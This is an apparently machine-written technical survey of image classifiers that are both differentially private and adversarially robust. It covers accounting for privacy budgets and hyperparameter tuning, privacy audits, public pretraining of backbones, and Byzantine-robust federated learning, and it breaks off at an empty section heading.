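Robust accuracy means little without the norm, radius, pixel scale and attack used. Reporting only one norm can mislead. Bu and Zhang's private and non-private ResNet18 smile classifiers did about equally well under ℓ∞ attacks because both failed almost completely, but the private one was clearly less robust under the ℓ2 attack. Plotting accuracy over several radii, up to the radius where it reaches zero, avoids this problem.

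The attack also has to be strong. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. Three of them follow gradients, while the fourth changes random square patches and keeps the changes that hurt the model. Combining attacks image by image matters because different attacks can succeed on different images. If PGD fools the model on 40 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack also fools it on 40, each attack alone gives 60% robust accuracy. But if only 20 images are in both sets, at least one attack succeeds on 60 images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

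The gradient-free check is essential for private models because of gradient masking. Boenisch and colleagues found that some private models look robust only under gradient-based attacks. If a model adds noise at test time, the attack also needs to average over that noise, since a single noisy gradient is unreliable.

### The privacy claim

The ε calculated for a training run can vary widely with the assumptions used. For an example run by Abadi and colleagues, the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 and the older composition theorem gave 9.34, so comparing models using different accountants can make the less private model look more private.

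Both figures assume that each record enters each batch independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), it is common to shuffle but quote the ε for independent sampling. A simple bound that is valid for shuffling treats each of the run's 100 passes through the data as a separate noisy release of the record's gradient, which gives ε ≈ 13. The true value may be lower, but there is no proof that it is as low as 1.26.

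The reported ε also depends on the choice of δ. If the privacy loss behaves like that of a single release with Gaussian noise, a run with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has ε ≈ 1.35 at δ = 10⁻³. The lower ε looks better but describes the same model, and δ = 10⁻³ is far too large for a dataset of 50,000 people.

Papers should also list any public data they use. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* lists a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 96.7% at ε = 1 for a method that starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and 81.4% at ε = 8 for one trained only on CIFAR-10. If the pretraining were not listed, stronger privacy would seem to improve accuracy. In both cases, ε covers only the CIFAR-10 images.

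### Choosing hyperparameters on private data

The clipping norm and learning rate do not affect the ε of a single run. But if a trainer tries many settings on private data and keeps the best, the choice of settings can leak information about that data.

In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a linear classifier on 40 points and tuned one hyperparameter, the penalty for misclassified points. On the original data, raising the penalty only reduced accuracy. After they added eight outliers, the best penalty was about 8. Anyone who sees the chosen value can therefore tell whether the outliers were in the data.

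Publishing only the best model from several private training runs can leak more than a single run does. Suppose a training algorithm with ε = 1 produces a poor model 73% of the time if Alice is in the data and 27% of the time if she is not. The trainer runs it ten times and publishes the best model. That model is poor only if all ten are poor, which happens 4.4% of the time with Alice and 0.0002% of the time without her. The ratio of these probabilities is e¹⁰, so the total ε is 10.

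Randomising the number of runs hides most of this. If the trainer draws the number from a geometric distribution with a mean of 10, a poor result has a probability of 21% with Alice and 3.5% without her, a ratio of only e^1.8. A poor result might now just mean that there were few runs. The known bounds for pure DP are as follows, where each run has privacy budget ε:

| Procedure | Total privacy budget |
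|---|---|
| Best of m runs, with m fixed | Up to mε |
| Best of a random number of runs, geometric distribution | 3ε |
| Best of a random number of runs, logarithmic distribution | 2ε |
| Any selection method that is even weakly useful | At least about 2ε |

Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved the 3ε bound and the lower limit in 2019, and Papernot and Steinke proved the 2ε bound. The smaller budget comes with a higher chance of trying only one setting. With a mean of 10 runs, that chance is 27% under the logarithmic distribution and 10% under the geometric one.

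For approximate DP, δ grows as well. *Differentially Private Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2026) restates a bound in which the total budget is (2 + γ)ε, for any γ > 0, and the total δ is a parameter τ times the sum of the δ values for all candidate settings. With 16 settings, τ = 50 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per run, the total δ is 0.008, so each run would need a much smaller δ.

These bounds assume that the trainer picks settings at random, so they do not cover a grid search that runs every setting once, like Bu and Zhang's, or a search that uses earlier results to pick the next setting. For a small grid, ordinary composition may be enough. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) cites earlier work in which careful composition often gave tighter bounds than Liu and Talwar's for a reasonable number of candidates. Eight runs with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ each would have a total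 ε of about 6.6 if each run behaves like a single Gaussian release, compared with 16 from simple addition.

The hyperparameter search can include the privacy budget itself. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose among runs with different budgets while keeping the privacy loss to about twice the budget of the selected run, even if the search included less private runs. This guarantee depends on which run is selected, whereas one stated in advance would have to use the largest budget in the search.

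The privacy loss from tuning DP-SGD may be lower than the general bounds imply. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, confirmed that the bounds are tight for some algorithms, but measured much less leakage when they attacked the tuning of DP-SGD. The most realistic attacker learned hardly more than from a single run. They also proved a better bound for tuning DP-SGD.

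A search for a robust model can score each candidate by its robust accuracy. If the validation images are also confidential, the trainer can add noise to the score. The attack on each image does not depend on the others, so one image changes the number of correct answers by at most 1, and robust accuracy needs no more noise than clean accuracy. Papernot and Steinke suggest stating two guarantees, one for the final run alone and one that also covers the search.

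### Proved and audited privacy

Privacy accounting gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower bound, so the true ε lies between the two. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, the proof or the code has a mistake.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) audits privacy by training a single model, whereas early audits trained hundreds. The auditor creates many special records, called canaries, and flips a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which ones were included. Under pure DP, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. If 90 guesses out of 100 are right, ε is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, this method found a lower bound of 1.8 for a network with a proved ε of 4, when the auditor could see the weights throughout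 training.

The number of guesses limits how large an ε an audit can detect. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would show only that ε is at least 3.5. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives a limit of 5.6 for 1,000 trials with a standard formula, so such an audit could never disprove a claimed ε of 8, even if the code added no noise. The paper's own method, which uses only the model's outputs, matches audits that use thousands of training runs by using synthetic canaries that interfere less with one another.

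Modi and colleagues showed in August 2026 that the audited ε can fall to almost zero while the proved ε stays the same. They trained with DP-SGD at a proved ε of 10 and regularly dropped the images with the most extreme gradients, up to 10% of the data in total. Test accuracy usually changed by less than 1.5 points. Each audited ε in the table comes from 400 small networks.

| Canary | Dataset | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with dropping |
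|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Adversarial example | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

The proof still holds because each image's score depends only on that image and the current private model. If two datasets differ by one record and the trainer drops the k highest-scoring records from each, the remaining datasets differ by at most one record.

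The audits find so little because the trainer drops the canaries before they have much effect. An audited ε of 0 means that these attacks failed, and a new one might succeed. The figures also rely on two common statistical shortcuts that tend to raise the audited ε and can invalidate it as a strict lower bound. Comparisons should therefore rank models by proved ε, since a weak audit would make a model look more private. They should report the audit separately, along with the number of trials and what the auditor could see.

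### Which results hold up

The 2025 replication study, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, tested 11 methods that claimed the best accuracy for private image classification. All 11 gave results consistent with the original papers in the original settings. Only seven kept their full advantage with other datasets, networks or budgets. These included large batches, several augmented copies per record, and DP-RandP. The other four fell short for different reasons:

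- **An extra normalisation layer** gained about 1 point, but the gain vanished when the study also reordered the network's layers. The original paper reported a single run.
- **A faster form of clipping** had only been tested on pretrained transformers, with no experiment to separate its effect from theirs. On one transformer it scored 95.05%, compared with 97.34% for ordinary clipping.
- **Automatic clipping** scored 98.14% on MNIST and ordinary clipping 98.15%. It does reduce tuning, which was its stated aim.
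- **Training only the first and last layers** did no better than training the last layer alone on most of six datasets. The original results came from one run on each setting.

Random variation between training runs makes it hard to judge whether one method beats another. One study trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 500 random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 57.90% to 63.47% at ε = 4, and from 76.03% to 79.64% without privacy. The study then simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times, presents the best three runs as a new method and compares them with three random runs. A common rule of thumb, which requires the gap to exceed the combined standard deviations, declared the fake method better in 382 of 1,000 simulations at ε = 4. A paired t-test did so in 174. Choosing a seed by its results also breaks the privacy guarantee, which relies on the noise not being selected.

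Testing at a single ε can also mislead. A method based on hand-designed image features was more accurate than augmented copies at ε = 1 (60.88% vs. 56.80%) but less accurate at ε = 8 (72.40% vs. 78.74%). Only three of the 11 original papers accounted for the privacy loss from their hyperparameter search. The study measured only clean accuracy, and there seems to be no similar replication for models that are both private and robust.

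### Building a frontier

Once the measurements are comparable, the next step is to find the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. The six models below are invented, and their robust accuracies all use the same norm and radius.

| Model | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | On the frontier? | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | On the frontier? |
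|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70% | 30% | Yes | 28% | Yes |
| B | 1 | 66% | 34% | Yes | 18% | No, A dominates |
| C | 3 | 78% | 40% | Yes | 37% | Yes |
| D | 3 | 75% | 39% | No, C dominates | 38% | Yes |
| E | 8 | 84% | 39% | Yes | 36% | Yes |
| F | 8 | 77% | 47% | Yes | 30% | No, C and E dominate |

Under PGD, F is the most robust model and D is the only one off the frontier. Under the stronger attack, B and F lose 16 and 17 points of robust accuracy and drop off the frontier, while D loses only one point and moves onto it.

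Correcting the privacy claims can change the frontier again. Suppose A was the best of many private runs and its total ε, counting all of them, is 3. C and D then dominate A, and B returns to the frontier as the only model with ε = 1. The robust accuracies of C and D differ by one point, which is well within the variation between seeds. Until there are more runs, it is reasonable to treat them as equal, which means that C dominates D.

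### Fitting a curve to the frontier

A frontier made of a few models has gaps. Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025), in *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, fill them by fitting an S-shaped curve to the best accuracy at each privacy budget:

$$h(\varepsilon)=b+\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(\ln\varepsilon-c)}}.$$

Here b is the lowest accuracy, b + L is the highest, k is the steepness and c is the value of ln ε at the curve's midpoint. The shape comes from a simple logistic regression with one feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the sign of x gives the label. Adding Laplace noise to the weight causes errors only if it flips the weight's sign, so the expected accuracy is 1 − ½e^(−Cε), where C depends on the size of the dataset and the weight. With C = 10, accuracy is 55% at ε = 0.01, 82% at ε = 0.1 and almost 100% at ε = 1. This gives an S-shaped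 curve when plotted against ln ε. Yang and colleagues found that S-shaped curves also fit the results of fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-100.

They tune each point on the curve with 20 runs and do not count the privacy loss from this search, arguing that outsiders see only the final model. The example with ten runs shows why releasing only the final model does not justify leaving out that loss.

No one seems to have fitted the curve 1 − ½e^(−Cε) to robust accuracy. In the one-feature case, an attacker with radius ρ can flip the prediction for every input within ρ of zero, so robust accuracy is (1 − ρ)(1 − ½e^(−Cε)), the same curve with a lower maximum. With more features, noise also tilts the decision boundary, which brings it closer to some inputs without changing their predicted labels. Robust accuracy would therefore probably need a larger ε than clean accuracy to approach its maximum.

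A curve for real networks would need the same norm, radius and attack at every point, and a hyperparameter search that selects for robust accuracy. Bu and Zhang's linear layers ranged from fairly robust to almost no robustness at the same ε, depending on the tuning target, so a curve through models tuned for clean accuracy would mostly reflect the tuning. Two checks can expose a poor search. The frontier can't fall below 10% on ten equally common classes, because a model that always predicts the same class scores 10% under any attack. It also can't fall as ε rises, because a model trained with ε = 2 also satisfies the guarantee for ε = 4.

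Adding clean accuracy to the plot of robust accuracy against ε turns the curve into a surface. A simpler option is to require a minimum clean accuracy, such as 80%, and plot the best robust accuracy at each ε. Five privacy budgets with 20 settings each would take 100 runs of DP-SGD with adversarial training, not counting repeats with new seeds.

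## Public pretraining and robust backbones

Adversarial training inside DP-SGD is slow, and privacy noise on every weight can make a network easier to attack. Training most of the network only on public data reduces both problems. The trainer starts with a backbone, a network pretrained on public images that turns each image into a list of numbers called features, then freezes it and uses DP-SGD to train only a linear layer that maps the features to classes. The backbone does not depend on the private records, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

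DP-SGD also adds less total noise when it trains fewer weights. ViT-B/32, a common vision transformer, has about 88 million parameters and produces 512 features per image. A linear layer for 45 classes has 23,085 parameters. With σ = C = 1, the noise in each gradient sum has a length of about 9,400 if DP-SGD trains the whole network and about 152 if it trains only the linear layer.

The backbone can also learn robust features beforehand, by adversarial training on public images. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, cite one hour for ordinary training of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and more than 20 hours for adversarial training. But the adversarial training happens only once and needs no clipping or noise, and the hospital does not have to run attacks during private training.

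Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, compared privately training only a linear layer with privately fine-tuning a whole ViT-B/32 pretrained on two billion web images. They tested both methods on detecting tumours in lymph-node images and classifying two sets of satellite photographs. Without privacy, full fine-tuning did better on both satellite tasks (58.2% vs. 42.1% and 93.6% vs. 91.7%). With ε between 0.3 and 5, the linear layer did better on all three tasks.

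However, their setup put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage. They used batches of 32, so with C = 1 the sum of the clipped gradients had a length of at most about 32, far below that of the noise. Training fewer weights can also lower accuracy. At ε = 8, Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100 and reached 83.6% with an optimiser that can change any weight, compared with 78.5% when they trained only the constant terms in each layer.

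### How a linear layer inherits robustness

Let g(x) be the frozen features of an image x, and suppose that they never change by more than L times the change in the image:

$$\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x'-x\|_2 .$$

The linear layer gives class j the score ⟨w_j, g(x)⟩ plus a constant. Let y be the class with the highest score and m_j its lead over class j. An attacker who moves the image by at most ρ moves the features by at most Lρ. That changes the lead by at most Lρ times the length of w_y − w_j, so the prediction cannot change if

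$$\rho < \min_{j\ne y}\frac{m_j}{L\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2}.$$

The argument does not depend on how the linear layer was trained, so it also holds for one trained with differential privacy. Privacy noise can increase the norm of the weights and shift the leads, but it cannot change L.

For example, suppose L = 2 and the hospital's classifier scores "tumour" above two other classes for a scan. The last column shows the radius after DP-SGD has added an independent error with standard deviation 0.05 to each of the 512 weights for every class. The errors lengthen each weight difference, and for simplicity we assume the leads stay the same.

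| Other class | Lead of "tumour" | Length of weight difference | Radius without noise | Radius with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scar | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Healthy | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The guaranteed radius is the smallest in each column, so noise reduces it from 0.30 to 0.20. Without noise, "healthy" is easier to reach than "scar", even though "scar" has the closer score, because the weights for "healthy" differ more from those for "tumour". A less robust backbone with L = 10 would reduce the radius far more than the noise does, from 0.30 to 0.06.

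Nobody knows a useful value of L for most large networks. Adversarial pretraining reduces the feature changes that attacks can find, but it does not prove a limit. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the argument that uses the actual change in the features instead of Lρ. Its experiments estimate this change with an attack, so they test the argument but do not certify robustness. With a backbone adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and a non-private linear layer for CIFAR-10, 13.4% of test images met the condition, and all of these withstood the ℓ∞ attack. Of all test images, 42.2% withstood it, so the condition missed most of the images that did.

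L also has to be small around the private images, and a backbone that is robust on one kind of image may not be on another. Nern and colleagues measured the average feature change under attack for a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet:

| Images | Average feature change | Clean accuracy of linear layer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of landscapes and streets | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
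| CIFAR-10, enlarged | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST, enlarged | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

On ImageNet, the feature change was 1.27. Unlike clean accuracy, the feature change predicts the collapse, and measuring it takes no labels. A hospital could measure it on public scans when choosing a backbone, but measuring it on patients' scans would use some of the privacy budget.

### What changes when every layer is fine-tuned

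Fine-tuning the backbone changes g, so a value of L measured beforehand no longer applies. Nern and colleagues compared the two approaches on adversarially pretrained backbones, without privacy:

| Pretraining data | New task | Linear layer, clean | Linear layer, robust | All layers, clean | All layers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 94.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Landscapes and streets | 78.5% | 56.8% | 90.1% | 7.5% |
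| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 98.6% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet | Landscapes and streets | 91.2% | 85.3% | 93.9% | 85.8% |

In the first row, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 23 points but destroyed almost all the robustness, with the average feature change rising from 0.98 to 8.93. In the third row, the frozen features were already fragile on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, and fine-tuning improved robustness. Freezing is therefore a good choice only if the backbone is already robust on the new images.

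Fine-tuning can reduce robustness within a few hundred steps. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 vision transformers during non-private fine-tuning with seven methods. On Caltech-256, a 256-class photograph dataset, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first uses its pretrained features and later picks up fragile patterns in the new data. They had pretrained the transformers without adversarial training and used a small ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, so the results don't show how much robustness an adversarially trained backbone would keep.

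Training only a few parameters sometimes gave a better balance of clean and robust accuracy. Li and colleagues measured this balance by the area under the Pareto frontier. On CIFAR-10, the area was 0.21 when they trained only the bias terms, 0.11 when they fine-tuned the full model, and 0.06 when they trained only a linear layer. The linear layer did not gain much robustness from the pretrained backbone.

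These results suggest stopping early, which would also suit private training, since fewer steps need less noise for the same ε. But choosing the stopping point by testing robust accuracy on private images also uses some of the privacy budget.

Liu and colleagues leave an ordinary backbone frozen and put a small robust autoencoder in front of it. They prove a limit on how much an attack can raise the loss on the new task, which depends on how closely the encoder's outputs match for clean and attacked versions of an image. But they train the autoencoder on the new task's data, so a hospital would have to train it privately. Ordinary DP-SGD accounting would not cover this, because the training loss compares each image with others in the batch, which causes the same problem as batch normalisation. Training the autoencoder on public scans would avoid the problem.

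### Private training on a robust backbone

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have privately fine-tuned an adversarially pretrained backbone and reported its robust accuracy. The closest studies lack either adversarial pretraining or privacy. Bu and Zhang privately trained linear layers on frozen SimCLRv2 features, which had no adversarial pretraining. For DP-CERT, Wu and colleagues privately fine-tuned a transformer with noisy copies of the images, but its pretraining was not adversarial either. Nern and colleagues used robust backbones but did not train privately.

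The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. The trainer could compute the features of each private image once, then train linear layers on them with and without DP-SGD, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of the same backbone. By the inheritance argument, the robust version should keep much of its advantage under privacy, because the noise affects only the last layer. The result would depend on how much the noise reduces the margins between classes, which can't be predicted from that argument.

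### Pretraining for tolerance to weight noise

A public backbone can also be prepared for the noise of DP-SGD itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DPAdapter*, build on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly. Each step has three parts:

1. Find the small change to the weights, within a fixed distance, that raises the loss most.
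2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights.
3. Undo the change and apply that gradient to the original weights.

SAM normally uses the same small batch to find the harmful weight change and to compute the gradient. DPAdapter uses 5,000 images to find the change, because a small batch gives a poor estimate of it, and 50 images to compute the gradient. It does all of this on public data. On private data, finding the change would break the usual privacy accounting, just as a shared image perturbation does.

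Wang and colleagues pretrained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (5,000 labelled training photographs in ten classes). The table gives the average clean accuracy over the three tasks at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.71% | 56.07% |
| Ordinary | 56.77% | 72.92% |
| SAM | 59.61% | 76.25% |
| DPAdapter | 61.42% | 77.09% |

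At ε = 4, DPAdapter gained 4.17 points over ordinary pretraining, but SAM alone accounted for 3.33 of those points. The gain was 6.7 points on STL-10, the smallest dataset, and 5.4 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.5 on SVHN.

The paper's "robust accuracy" is accuracy after adding random noise to the weights, which is different from accuracy under adversarial examples. For example, if a linear classifier scores an input x by ⟨w, x⟩, changing the weights by a vector of length 0.5 can change the score by up to 0.5 times the length of x, while changing the input by the same amount can change it by up to 0.5 times the length of w.

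A linear classifier that predicts the sign of w · x gives a score of 1 when w = (1, 10) and x = (1, 0). A weight change of length 0.5 can lower the score by at most 0.5, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but an input change of the same length can lower it by about 5 and flip the prediction. When w = (0.1, 0) and x = (10, 0), the score is still 1, but only the weight change can flip the prediction. DPAdapter's gains are therefore evidence that it reduces the accuracy lost to private training, but not that the resulting models resist attack.

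### When public and private data differ

The benefit of pretraining depends on how well the public features suit the private task. Xu and Chen tested this by pretraining networks on upright images, then privately fine-tuning and testing them on rotated ones. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Rotation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 94% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
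| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

Their small network had reached 58% on upright CIFAR-10 images when trained privately from scratch, so a rotation of 22.5° removes nearly all of the advantage of pretraining. This comparison is rough because training from scratch could use CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, whereas Xu and Chen took the rotated fine-tuning images from the test set of 10,000. They also did not train from scratch on rotated images, which would be the right baseline.

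Their theory models the difference between the datasets as an angle θ between the old and new class patterns. The initial loss on the new task grows with θ, and if it exceeds the loss of a randomly initialised network, pretraining can do worse than starting from scratch. Like their robustness result, this result is only an upper bound on the loss.

Thaker and colleagues found that pretraining still helped on data very different from the public images. Without fine-tuning, their pretrained model scored 51.2% at detecting tumours, where guessing gives 50%, and 1.64% on a satellite task with 62 classes, where guessing gives 1.6%. Yet private training on its features beat private training from scratch on all three tasks, by up to 67%. A backbone pretrained on two billion varied images probably has more useful features for a new task than one trained on a single small dataset in one orientation.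 A backbone pretrained on only 14 million images gave lower accuracy than the larger one, but still beat training from scratch.

One explanation for the benefit of public pretraining assumes that the correct weights for every task, public or private, lie in the same k-dimensional subspace of the d features. Public tasks provide enough information to estimate this subspace, even if they don't show where in it the private task's weights lie. The private learner then has to find only k numbers. With d = 512 and k = 20, the typical length of the noise falls from 22.6σC to 4.5σC. A poor estimate from the public data adds error, and the benefit disappears if the private task depends on features outside the subspace.

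### Whether public data are really public

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* that data scraped from the web may be sensitive. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1. A user named Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The privacy guarantee is valid, but it covers only the messages, whereas the number came from the pretraining data. GPT-2 had in fact memorised the phone number of a real Peter W., who had once included it in a report to the government.

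One reply is that the harm came when someone put the information online. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a model can spread the information far beyond its original context, much as doxing harms people by gathering details already public but hard to find. Another reply is that developers should explain the guarantee better. Tramèr and colleagues answer that people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and that dividing data into protected and unprotected tiers makes it harder. They worry that such leaks could damage trust in uses where DP covers all the data, such as a census.

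They suggest pretraining on carefully curated data, on data whose owners have consented, or with differential privacy. DP-RandP avoids the issue for images by pretraining on synthetic pictures. At ε = 8, however, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 12 points below the 97.1% reached by the ImageNet-pretrained transformer that Hudişteanu and colleagues fine-tuned.

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that common benchmarks exaggerate the value of public data. Every CIFAR-10 class is also an ImageNet class, and CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without seeing any of its training images. That is perfect privacy (ε = 0), but it is weak evidence about tasks that are rare on the web. Thaker and colleagues address this objection directly with their tumour and satellite results, as do Leonard Berrada and colleagues in a 2023 study that came close to non-private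 accuracy on chest X-rays after public pretraining. Tramèr and colleagues accept the chest X-ray result as evidence that pretraining can transfer to medical data, but point out that the study did not include private training from scratch for comparison, so it cannot show how much the pretraining helped.

Their remaining concern is that the best pretrained models are too large for users to run themselves, so people may have to send private data to a cloud service. Thaker and colleagues reply that training only a linear layer takes far less memory and computation. The hospital must still run the backbone on every scan, and its own machines can do this for a network the size of ViT-B/32 but not for the largest models.

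Adversarial pretraining could strengthen the first objection. Adversarially trained networks tend to be more vulnerable to membership inference, so a robust backbone may reveal more than an ordinary one about the people in its public training images, and the hospital's ε would not cover them.

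## Privacy and malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model without pooling their scans. At each step, a central server sends the current weights to every hospital. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own scans and sends it back as its update, and the server combines the updates to adjust the weights. Some hospitals may be Byzantine workers, who can collude and send any update they like. The server sees every update, and an update can reveal a lot about the scans behind it, so honest hospitals may want privacy even from the server. The usual defences against Byzantine workers and privacy leaks interfere with each other.

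### Central and local differential privacy

Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, distinguish two ways to add noise for differential privacy (DP). Under central DP, a trusted server receives the exact updates and adds noise before changing the model. Under local DP, each participant adds noise to its own update before sending it, which also protects the update from the server.

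Local DP needs much more noise in total than adding noise at a trusted server. Suppose 100 hospitals take part, and hiding one hospital's update takes noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. A trusted server adds this noise once to the sum, so the average update has an error of 0.01 per coordinate. If each hospital adds its own noise, the 100 draws partly cancel, but the average still has an error of 0.1. The variance is 100 times larger with local DP, and in general this factor equals the number of participants.

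A differential privacy guarantee can protect a single patient's record (record-level privacy) or a hospital's entire dataset (user-level privacy). User-level privacy implies record-level privacy at the same ε, and Xie and colleagues point out that it may also give better protection when one participant poisons many records.

### Robust aggregation

A server that averages the updates has no protection against even one Byzantine worker. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose output a minority of workers cannot move very far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, where f is the largest number of Byzantine workers the server expects.

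| Update | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Hospital B | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Hospital C | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Hospital D | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Hospital E (Byzantine) | −50 | 40 |
| *Average of the honest hospitals* | 1.10 | −0.60 |
| *Average of all five* | −9.12 | 7.52 |
| *Median* | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| *Trimmed mean* | 1.03 | −0.53 |

Hospital E reverses the sign of both averages but barely affects the median or the trimmed mean. The last two work well here because the honest hospitals roughly agree, which limits how far E can shift them.

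### How privacy noise hides malicious updates

Suppose 80 honest and 20 Byzantine hospitals each send a value for some weight, and the honest values follow a bell curve. If all 20 Byzantine hospitals send very low values, the median of the 100 values is about the 30th lowest of the 80 honest ones, which is 0.32 standard deviations below the honest average. The attackers' influence is therefore proportional to the spread of the honest updates, which local DP noise widens.

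The attackers can also shift the median of every weight at once. Suppose honest updates have length at most 1 and privacy noise gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 0.1. The median then moves by 0.032 in each coordinate. In a model with 10,000 weights, this adds up to a shift of length 3.2, over three times the longest possible honest update. The noise in the honest average has a length of about 1.1, but it points in a new random direction at each step and largely cancels out over a long run, while the attackers can push in the same direction every time.

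Attackers can do damage without sending extreme values, which would be easy to spot in a log of updates. In a well-known attack called "A Little Is Enough", the Byzantine workers all send the honest average shifted by about 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate. Each value looks ordinary, and the shift can be larger when the honest workers add more noise.

### When the standard guarantees fail

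Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, asked whether the existing proofs for robust aggregators survive local noise. Those proofs rely on a condition called the variance-to-norm ratio, which requires the spread of the honest gradients to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. With privacy noise, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{V + 8d\,\dfrac{C^2}{\varepsilon^2 b^2}\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\text{length of the true gradient}} \;\le\; k .$$

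Here V is the variance of the honest gradients before noise, d is the number of parameters, C is the largest possible gradient length and b is each worker's batch size. The limit k depends on the aggregator and on the share of Byzantine workers. The privacy budget ε is for a single training step, so the total for the whole run is larger.

The noise part of the numerator grows with √d and shrinks as the batch size b grows, so b has to grow in proportion to √d. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that each worker needs a batch of more than 5,000 under minimum-diameter averaging, a rule that averages the n − f updates that lie closest together. That figure leaves out constants. When they are included, with 10% Byzantine workers, ε just below 1 per step and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires about 15,000 images per worker at every step,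 even if the true gradient has its maximum length. With the median, the batch size must also grow with the square root of the number of workers.

The experiment used a model with only 69 parameters and 11 workers, up to five of them Byzantine. With a batch size of 50, training tolerated either the privacy noise or the attack alone but did noticeably worse when they were combined. With a batch size of 500, it tolerated the combination.

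A follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), proves that no aggregator can meet the original condition once any privacy noise is added. Near a minimum of the loss, the true gradient shrinks to zero while the noise stays the same, so the ratio of noise to gradient grows without limit. The paper relaxes the condition, requiring it only where the gradient is larger than some threshold. Training is then guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient is about as small as the threshold, and larger batches lower the threshold.

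The follow-up's experiments used a network with 79,510 parameters, trained on Fashion-MNIST with 15 workers. Under the more serious attacks, each worker needed a batch of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy of private training without attackers at a batch of about 50. With six Byzantine workers, the strongest attack and ε = 0.05 per step, accuracy stayed below 60% even with a batch of 1,500, compared with about 85% for an ordinary network.

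These results show that the old proofs fail, but training may still work. The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, and in some runs the network learned reasonably well despite violating the relaxed condition. A note at the start of the follow-up now calls its definition of Byzantine resilience restrictive and refers readers to a later analysis.

### The trilemma

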